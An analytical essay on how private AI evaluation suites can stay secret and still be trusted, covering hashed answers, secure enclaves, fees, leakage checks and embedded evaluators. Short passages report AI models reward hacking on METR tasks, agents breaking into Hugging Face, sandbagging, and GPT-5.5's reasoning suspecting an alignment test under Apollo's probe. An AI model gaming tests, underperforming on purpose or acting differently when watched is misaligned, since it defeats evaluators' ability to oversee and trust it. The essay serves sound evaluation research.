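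**Hashmarks** borrow a method that websites use to store passwords. A hash function turns text into a string of characters that nobody can practically turn back into the original. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) describes a procedure in which experts write questions and hash the answers. An auditor sends the questions to other experts, compares the hashes of their answers without reading the answers themselves, and keeps the questions on which enough experts agree. A developer then hashes its model's answer to each published question and checks whether it matches the experts' hash.

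Changing one character of an answer changes its whole hash, so each question needs a single exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical. The answer must also be hard to guess. Bricman suggests a deliberately slow hash that takes about a minute on one processor core. At that speed, an attacker using one core could find a yes-or-no answer in about two minutes at most, and could test a list of 10,000 chemical names in a week. With 100 cores, testing the whole list would take less than two hours. One core could do it in the same time if a language model could narrow the list to the 100 likeliest names.

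For dangerous capabilities, the greater weakness is that anyone can read the questions, which may show attackers what to work on. Bricman considers adding decoy questions, but they make the score harder to interpret. If a tenth of the questions are dangerous, a model could score 90% without answering any of the dangerous ones correctly, or 10% by answering only those correctly. A developer could also get an alarming result and announce a low score.

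**TRUCE**, which Rajore and colleagues built at Microsoft Research India, supports the other approaches in the table and also lets an evaluator run open-weight models itself. They measured speed and data use with Llama 2 7B, a small model by current standards, on a test of 5,153 items. Each item took only 1% longer on encrypted hardware than on an ordinary computer run by a trusted third party. Multi-party computation, in which two computers exchange data that neither can read, was about 230 times slower. At the measured speeds, the whole test would take almost 18 hours instead of less than five minutes, and it would move 199,000 gigabytes of data instead of 26. Multi-party computation needs no special hardware, but both sides have to know the model's architecture, which many developers keep secret.

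**Secure enclaves** are fast enough for practical use. In 2024 Anthropic and the British institute tried one with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), they used GPT-2 and a set of biology questions, both already public, so the trial put no confidential material at risk.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) reports the first trial with real secrets on both sides. The trial tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed, including some about biological weapons and cyberattacks. The auditing nonprofit AVERI encrypted the prompts and judged the model's responses. Singapore's institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts.

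Both sides first approve the software. The enclave then produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and each side checks that the fingerprint matches what they approved. They send in the encrypted model and prompts only after this check succeeds. The enclave runs the test, releases the results to whichever side they agreed on, and shuts down.

The protection depends mainly on the chip maker and the cloud provider not working together to break it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that the cloud provider must also guard the chips against physical attack. In the 2026 trial, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the fingerprint, so AVERI still had to trust Google a good deal. AVERI also couldn't inspect all the code, because rewriting the model to use only open software would have taken too much work. Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or OpenMined,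 disclose both problems.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that such evaluations were one to four years away, and called it unclear how well current hardware could resist an attack. The Google trial took place within that time, but it used a single chip, and the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues write that the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. If enclaves become routine, suites could safely have more users. In the club-size example, cutting each member's leak risk from 5% to 1% more than doubled the club size that was best for members.

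### What should access cost?

Testing one more model costs little compared with building a suite, but it puts the suite's validity at risk. In the illustrative budget, each model costs $40,000 to test. Suppose each run also has a 1% chance of causing a leak that forces the evaluator to replace tasks worth $1.65 million. The expected damage is $16,500, so the full cost of a run is $56,500. If ten developers split the first-year budget equally, each would pay $230,000. A uniform fee at that level would turn away a developer willing to pay $100,000, even though testing its model would cost only $56,500.

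Basing fees on size can avoid this. Suppose four of the ten developers are large and the other six can pay only $60,000 each. If all ten take part, the large developers pay $485,000 each. If the evaluator insists on equal fees, the small developers drop out and the large ones pay $515,000 each for the suite and their own runs. The large developers therefore save $120,000 in total by letting the small ones pay less.

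That saving is only slightly more than the $99,000 of expected damage from six extra runs. If each run had a 2% chance of causing a leak, the expected damage would be about $198,000, and the large developers would be better off without the small ones. The public might still want the small developers' models tested, and could pay the difference.

Free access makes sense for a developer that can't pay, if its model might be dangerous to other people. The evaluator should run the tasks for free instead of giving the developer a copy, and a donor or government has to cover the $56,500. For an open-weight model that the evaluator runs on its own machines, the risk of a leak is much smaller and the cost is close to $40,000.

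*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeerBench, a testing system open to any genuine team for a fee that covers only computing. PeerBench would replace some of its questions every round, but the fee would not cover the cost of writing new ones.

Existing evaluators are funded in different ways. ARC Prize relies on donations, including money from five AI companies whose support it announced in 2025. It also pays some of the people it tests, refunding up to $2,500 of the cost of setting a new record that it verifies. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money for other assessments.

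An evaluator that charges should charge for each run. With a flat annual fee, a developer can test every new version of its model at no extra cost, and every score reveals a little more about the hidden tasks. A fee that rises with each run would discourage such frequent testing.

### Who gets shut out?

ARC Prize's income rule keeps out small companies with closed models. The organization reasons that a company with many paying customers has to make its models work well in general, not just on one benchmark. A start-up can still test itself on the public tasks, but ARC Prize will consider verifying its result on hidden ones only if it publishes its whole system, which would mean giving away its product.

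Wohnig and colleagues object that the owner of a private test alone decides who takes it, what it contains and how it is scored. An owner influenced by large developers could use that power against their rivals. The simplest protection is to give every developer the same access and to explain each refusal publicly. ARC Prize publishes its criteria, gives donors no special access to hidden tasks, and excludes staff and board members from decisions about any developer in which they have an interest. It still has discretion over which models to test.

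Poorer countries can read published scores for free, but they have little say in what the tests cover. A suite written in English by American and British experts may miss dangers that appear in other languages or depend on local conditions. In the Google trial, Singapore's institute brought its own questions to a model it did not possess, which suggests a remedy. But Singapore is rich, and the trial took a lot of staff time. A donor could pay for a shared enclave and a standard contract so that institutes with less money could do the same.

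An evaluator can legitimately refuse a country the full suite for security reasons, but not because the country is poor. It can judge each institute by how it stores secrets and vets its staff. If an institute falls short, the evaluator can still run tests at its request, give it detailed results and pay its experts to write new tasks.

### When a developer trains on what it saw

A developer that has seen the tasks can train its model on them to raise its score. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer could also make its model underperform on those tasks or behave safely only on them. This is the greater risk in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

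SecureBio regularly compares scores on its shared tasks and its holdout sets to check that developers obey its ban on training. An unusually high or low score on the shared tasks would be suspicious. ARC Prize makes a similar comparison before it verifies an independent entry. For ARC-AGI-2, scores on the public and semi-private sets must be within three percentage points of each other.

As with FrontierMath's holdout set, chance makes such comparisons unreliable. If a system can solve half of all such tasks, its scores on two random sets of 120 would differ by more than three percentage points nearly two-thirds of the time. Matching the sets for difficulty reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. ARC Prize also watches whether the gap between public and semi-private scores narrows over time, which could mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked or that models have become better at tasks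 they have never seen.

If ARC Prize finds that a developer has cheated, it can cancel the result, say so publicly and ban the developer permanently. These penalties are a serious threat to a company that wants to advertise a high score, but not to one that would rather avoid a dangerous-capability evaluation altogether.

A developer may need to see some failures in detail to fix its model. An evaluator can show the developer a few of the tasks on which the model gave dangerous help, retire those tasks, and test the repaired model on tasks the developer has never seen.

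## Does secrecy undermine trust in the results?

Secrecy makes a result harder to check, but not worthless. An evaluator can remove most doubts about coverage, scoring and favoritism by publishing how its test works and letting a few independent people inspect the tasks. Readers may still wonder whether the evaluator tried hard enough to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, but publishing the tasks would not settle that either.

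### The argument for distrust

Critics of private suites tend to raise several complaints together. Set out as a single argument, they run as follows:

1. Outsiders cannot see the tasks, so they cannot tell whether a suite measures what its owner says it measures.
2. They cannot find mistakes in the tasks or the scoring.
3. They cannot reproduce the score.
4. They cannot tell whether the evaluator favored a particular developer.
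5. Nobody should trust a result that they cannot check in these ways.
6. Therefore, outsiders should not trust the results of private suites.

Secrecy only partly hides what an evaluator's tests cover, because the evaluator can publish a list of subjects, the share of tasks in each and a few samples. Readers must still trust that the list is accurate and the samples are typical. They have some reason for caution, since private tests in Dave and colleagues' simulation could mislead people even though nobody cheated.

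Scoring mistakes can be large. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's test of GPT-5.4, in which the first count of successes implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had earned some of those successes through reward hacking, or getting credit by a shortcut instead of doing the task. Excluding them cut the estimate to about 6 hours. An outsider with only a copy of the tasks could not have made this correction, because the evidence was in the records of what the model did. Publishing a test also does not guarantee that somebody will find its faults. Anyone could read SWE-bench Verified, yet most of the 138 problems that OpenAI audited in 2026 had serious flaws.

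Reproducing a score also requires knowing the test's settings as well as its tasks. OpenAI cites a British test of cyber skills in which raising a model's token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved its performance by up to 59%. A researcher who had every task but did not know the budget could get a very different score. A team that the owner admits to a private suite can repeat the test closely if it knows the settings, so secrecy prevents only outsiders from reproducing the result.

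Even someone who reads all the tasks may miss favoritism. Wohnig and colleagues say that the organizers of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, chose five models and kept only questions that all five failed. Each question may be fair, but the selection puts those five models at a disadvantage against any new one. In an extreme case, models A and B can each solve half of all possible tasks, but the organizers keep only tasks that A solves and B fails, so A scores 100% and B scores 0%. Readers could discover the bias from the selection rule, which an evaluator can publish, but not from the questions alone. Similarly, the concerns about FrontierMath were about who owned the problems and could read them. The grading bias that Bansal and Maini simulated would not show up in a list of questions either.

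The fifth premise is too strong. Investors rely on audited accounts without seeing a company's invoices. *Frontier AI Auditing* agrees that outsiders should be skeptical of companies that check their own work, but argues that openness alone is not enough, because many details of AI systems should stay confidential and take expertise to interpret. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and product-testing laboratories under strict terms. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, points out that this works only if people trust the checkers to be impartial, competent and professional.

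A more defensible premise is that a result deserves trust only if someone competent and independent has been able to check it. Many private suites would not meet that standard today, but they could do so without publishing any of their tasks.

### Hiding the content and publishing the design

Truong and colleagues distinguish a test's content from its design, and propose keeping the content secret and publishing the design. The content includes the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the formula that combines the marks into a score. They call the ability a test should measure its "construct".

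Truong and colleagues compare existing tests by how much of their content and design is public. Stanford publishes almost everything about HELM, including the prompts and the models' outputs, so anyone can check it and any developer can train on it. Scale AI hides the tasks in its SEAL leaderboards and reveals only part of the design. Truong and colleagues want tests with content as secret as SEAL's and a design as open as HELM's.

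It is unclear whether the scoring rules should be secret. The paper counts them as content to hide, but it also includes "scoring criteria" in the design that evaluators should publish. Its discussion of Chatbot Arena supports hiding them, because companies that know the ranking formula can adapt their models to it. But a secret formula also makes favoritism easy to hide, since an evaluator could give more weight to tasks its client does well on. A reasonable compromise is to publish the general formula, such as equal weight for every task, and keep secret only the answers and marking rules for particular tasks.

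There is also disagreement about how much of the design to reveal. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter, recommends publishing the construct and some public stand-ins for the hidden tasks, but keeping the tasks and the distribution they are drawn from private. This prevents developers from learning which subjects the test neglects, but it also keeps that information from the public. An evaluator could show the distribution to an auditor, who would check that it fits the published description.

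Sometimes even the design of a test is secret. In August 2026 the Trump administration finalized a framework for testing new models for safety and cybersecurity risks but kept the details private, according to AInauten's *The White House’s plan to vet potentially dangerous AI*. If the government announced that a model had passed, readers could not tell what the model had been unable to do without knowing the criteria. The government could publish the criteria without revealing the test questions.

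### The SAT and face recognition

Two older tests show that people can trust a score without seeing the questions. The College Board, which owns the SAT, bans test takers from disclosing the questions and supervises every sitting. Its studies of how well scores predict college grades cover all four years and different demographic groups, so colleges can judge whether the score is useful to them.

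NIST has taken a similar approach in its Face Recognition Vendor Test. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs it on images the companies have never seen. NIST often keeps the images secret even after a test ends. It publishes standard error rates, such as how often a program wrongly matches two different people, and has reported on demographic bias. Any company can take part, and NIST sells no face recognition software of its own. Truong and colleagues rate the openness of the design as only moderate, because outsiders learn little about the specific tasks, but rate trust in the organization as high.

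Neither precedent fully applies to AI models. Students remember few of the SAT's questions, but a closed model's developer can record every question an evaluator sends. NIST avoids this problem because companies give it their software, which developers of leading closed models rarely do. Unless the developer agrees to use a secure enclave, the evaluator has to send its questions to the company most able to misuse them.

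Validity is harder to demonstrate as well. The College Board can compare scores with later grades, and NIST can know whether two photographs show the same person, but an evaluator of biological risks has no comparable outcomes to check against. The best available substitute is checking whether scores on a cheap automated test predict the results of human uplift trials. But Britain's AI Security Institute has acknowledged that it does not know how well its automated tests predict the results of its more expensive ones. An evaluator that published its whole design today might therefore have little evidence of validity to include.

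Students and face recognition companies want high scores, so the main worry when testing them is cheating. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the greater worry is a low score that comes from lack of effort. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent that, so an evaluator of dangerous capabilities has to publish more about how it ran the test than the College Board does.

### Why two kinds of transparency have opposite effects

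Esposito and Zhang reach a similar conclusion with a model of how validity changes over time. They distinguish item-level transparency, which means revealing live tasks, from procedural transparency, which means revealing how the evaluator writes tasks, chooses experts, checks for contamination and governs itself. In their model, next year's validity is

B_next = (1 − δ) × B + A

where B is this year's validity, δ is the share of it that wears out, and A is the validity that the evaluator adds by renewing the test.

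They assume that revealing tasks increases contamination and practice (z), and that more of either makes the test wear out faster. They also assume that revealing procedures makes the evaluator more accountable (a), and that an accountable evaluator renews its test better. If τ_I is item-level transparency and τ_G is procedural transparency, then

∂B_next/∂τ_I = −(∂δ/∂z) × (∂z/∂τ_I) × B < 0

∂B_next/∂τ_G = (∂A/∂a) × (∂a/∂τ_G) > 0

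Every factor on the right is positive by assumption, so the first result, which has a minus sign, is negative and the second is positive. The model also includes the evaluator's independence from developers, which raises validity through accountability, as procedural transparency does.

Suppose a test keeps its tasks and procedures secret. It starts the year with a validity of 100, loses 20% of that over the year and gains 15 points from renewal, so it ends at 95. If publishing the tasks raises the loss to 50%, the test ends the year at 65. If publishing only the procedures raises the gain from 15 points to 25, it ends at 105.

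The result depends on the assumption that each kind of transparency has only one effect. Readers of published tasks might also report mistakes, which would make the evaluator more accountable and add a positive term to the first equation. In the example, their corrections would have to add more than 30 to outweigh the damage. Procedural transparency could also do some harm because, as Bucknall and colleagues warn, details of a method can help developers prepare. So Esposito and Zhang have not proved that the two effects are always opposite. Their assumptions are most plausible for a new test, which has a lot of validity to lose, and least plausible for one that the evaluator is about to retire.

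The equations also describe whether a test is valid but leave out whether anyone has reason to believe that it is. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that an opaque private benchmark may be less contaminated and still be less credible.

### Ways to check a hidden test

**Publishing retired tasks** lets outsiders look for errors in past scores. Wohnig and colleagues add that an evaluator must never use a published question for a new score. If the evaluator in the illustrative budget published the tasks it replaced, readers would see half of the original 100 after a year. But evaluators tend to retire tasks that have become too easy, so the first batch may not be typical of the rest. Readers learn of a mistake only after others have relied on the score, and an evaluator can never publish the most hazardous tasks.

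An evaluator can show that it did not change the tasks after seeing the results by committing to them in advance. Before testing begins, it runs each task, with its answer and scoring rule, through a hash function and publishes the resulting strings of characters. Later it reveals a random selection of tasks, and anyone can hash them and compare the strings. Wohnig and colleagues include this procedure in their PeerBench design. If the evaluator had rewritten a question to help a favored model, the strings for that task would not match. If it had altered 10 of 100 tasks, a random selection of 20 would include at least one of them about 90% of the time.

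As with hashmarks, somebody could guess a short task and its answer, so the evaluator should add random text to each task before hashing it. The evaluator must not control the random selection, or it could avoid the tasks it had altered. It also has to announce which commitment belongs to which test. Otherwise it could commit to five suites, run them all and reveal only the one with the most convenient result. For hazardous tasks, a vetted auditor, rather than the public, can make the comparison.

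A commitment doesn't prove that the evaluator wrote good tasks or used them. A secure enclave could help verify their use by recording the hash of the tasks it received, but the public would learn nothing from that record unless the parties agreed to release it. After the double-blind trial with Google's Gemini model, AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published a safety score, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*.

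**An outside audit of the tasks** checks for errors and gaps in coverage more directly. An auditor can read the tasks under a confidentiality agreement, compare them with the published design, and check the grading against some transcripts. At the illustrative budget's rate of ten hours and $1,500 per task, checking 20 tasks would cost $30,000, or about 1.3% of the first-year total. Reading only a sample also limits what the auditor could leak.

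The public then has to trust the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the American board that inspects accounting firms. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The paper also defines four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. A similar scale for private suites could distinguish an auditor who only read a description of the tasks from one who read the tasks and watched the test.

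A second evaluator with its own suite can check the conclusion without seeing the first evaluator's tasks. This is especially useful when the second team gets a more alarming result, because a model that completes a dangerous task under fair conditions has shown that it can do it. If neither team finds a dangerous ability, both may have missed it. The results can also differ by chance or because one suite is harder. If each suite has 100 tasks and the model can solve half of all such tasks, the two scores will often differ by 7 percentage points by luck alone.

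A second suite could cost more than $2 million extra. A cheaper option is to have one organization write the tasks and another run them. *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that developers give their private tests to outside organizations, which would run them on many companies' models and share only the results. A developer could then no longer adjust the runs of its own test to favor its own model, but it could still have trained that model on the tasks.

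**Reporting every run** prevents an evaluator or a developer from publishing only the most convenient score. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena and published only the strongest, according to Truong and colleagues. More openness about the prompts would not have exposed this, because the distortion came from omitting the other scores. An evaluator could announce each official test before it starts, number every run and explain any that it discards. The developer of a closed model has its own record of the requests, so each side could contradict a false log from the other, unless they agreed to hide a run together.

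A log of scores is more informative when it comes with the details that OpenAI recommends for outside evaluations. The report should state what claim the test supports, which version of the model the evaluator used, what tools and budget the model had, and how the evaluator checked for reward hacking, contamination, refusals and faulty tasks. OpenAI has a stake in how evaluators test its models, and it asks them to include at least a baseline run with its own Codex software. Even so, these details would make it easier to catch an evaluator that made too little effort.

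### What embedded evaluators may publish

The first embedded assessments were small. METR's March 2026 review of Anthropic's monitoring systems took one employee three weeks, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

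More lasting arrangements followed in the autumn:

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each evaluator |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | Evaluators publish independently |
| Company's rights | May require narrow redactions | May redact confidential information and request delays |

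Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Under both Anthropic's terms and those in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), an evaluator can publish a conclusion that the company dislikes. That matters more for trust than the right to publish every piece of evidence.

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. Readers learned METR's conclusion but could not judge the missing evidence for themselves. They are in the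 same position when an evaluator publishes a score from a private suite.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which predates both arrangements, recommends further protections. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months and say whether any redaction affects their conclusions. Developers would have to give the evaluator reasons for denying a request for information, and would later publish their responses to the evaluator's recommendations. A time limit on delays would also help, because a warning about a dangerous model is much less useful after the model's release.

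These assessments mostly examine companies' internal safeguards, but an embedded evaluator with access to the training data could also search it for tasks leaked from a private suite, which no outsider can do. The evaluator would have to keep readable copies of the tasks out of the developer's systems, perhaps by comparing hashes of short passages. That would find exact copies but miss close imitations.

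### What is known about trust

There is little direct evidence about which of these measures make people trust a result. Researchers have mostly studied what evaluators disclose and what experts think they should disclose. *Audit Cards* drew on interviews, earlier research and governance frameworks to identify six things readers need to know: who the auditors are, what they examined, how they did it, what access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. It found that most evaluation reports omit important parts of this information, such as the auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest. An evaluator could disclose nearly all of it without revealing any tasks.

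ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government publication, also advises evaluators to say why they developed a test, which risks it covers and in what settings the results apply. The Cato Institute (2026), an American think tank that favors limited government, argues that testing should give the public a second opinion on developers' safety claims, and that the US government's approach fails to build trust. Neither publication measures what persuades people.

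A more systematic study of expert opinion began in 2026. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes Evals-consensus, a project to find agreement on evaluation practices among people from government, universities, industry and other groups. The project uses the Delphi method, in which participants answer several rounds of questions and can revise their answers after seeing the group's answers. The organizers published their plan in advance, which makes it harder to adjust the method to get a preferred result. But a Delphi study can establish only what its participants agree on, and they might agree that a practice inspires confidence even if it does little to make scores more accurate.

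An experiment could test this more directly by showing people a mix of accurate and inaccurate evaluation reports, varying what each report disclosed, and measuring which disclosures helped readers tell the accurate reports from the inaccurate ones. A disclosure that made readers trust every report more would fail, because they would also trust the inaccurate ones more.

### Which doubts can evaluators remove?

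| Doubt | How to address it without publishing live tasks | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The suite doesn't cover what its owner claims | A published design, and an auditor who compares it with the tasks | Dangers that nobody thought to include |
| The scores contain mistakes | Independent checks of tasks and transcripts | Rare mistakes outside the sample |
| Nobody else can reproduce the result | Published settings, and a second team that runs the suite | Most people still can't repeat the test |
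| The evaluator favored a developer | Advance commitments, a log of every run, and disclosure of funding and access | Subtle differences in effort |
| The developer trained on the tasks | A comparison with tasks the developer has never seen, or a search of its training data | Training on close imitations |

Publishing the live tasks would let anyone try to reproduce a result, but it would make the doubt about whether models were trained on those tasks much worse. Publishing hazardous tasks would also be dangerous in itself. A few well-chosen readers can reduce the remaining doubts, about coverage and mistakes, nearly as well as the whole public could.

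Evaluators have more trouble showing that a low score means a model is safe. A better setup might have revealed more, and some models may deliberately do badly. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by creating a situation in which high scores might lead the developer to block the model's release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in a version without the threat. Apollo needed access to the model's reasoning to discover this. Publishing the questions would not have revealed it, and could have made later models more likely to recognize the test.
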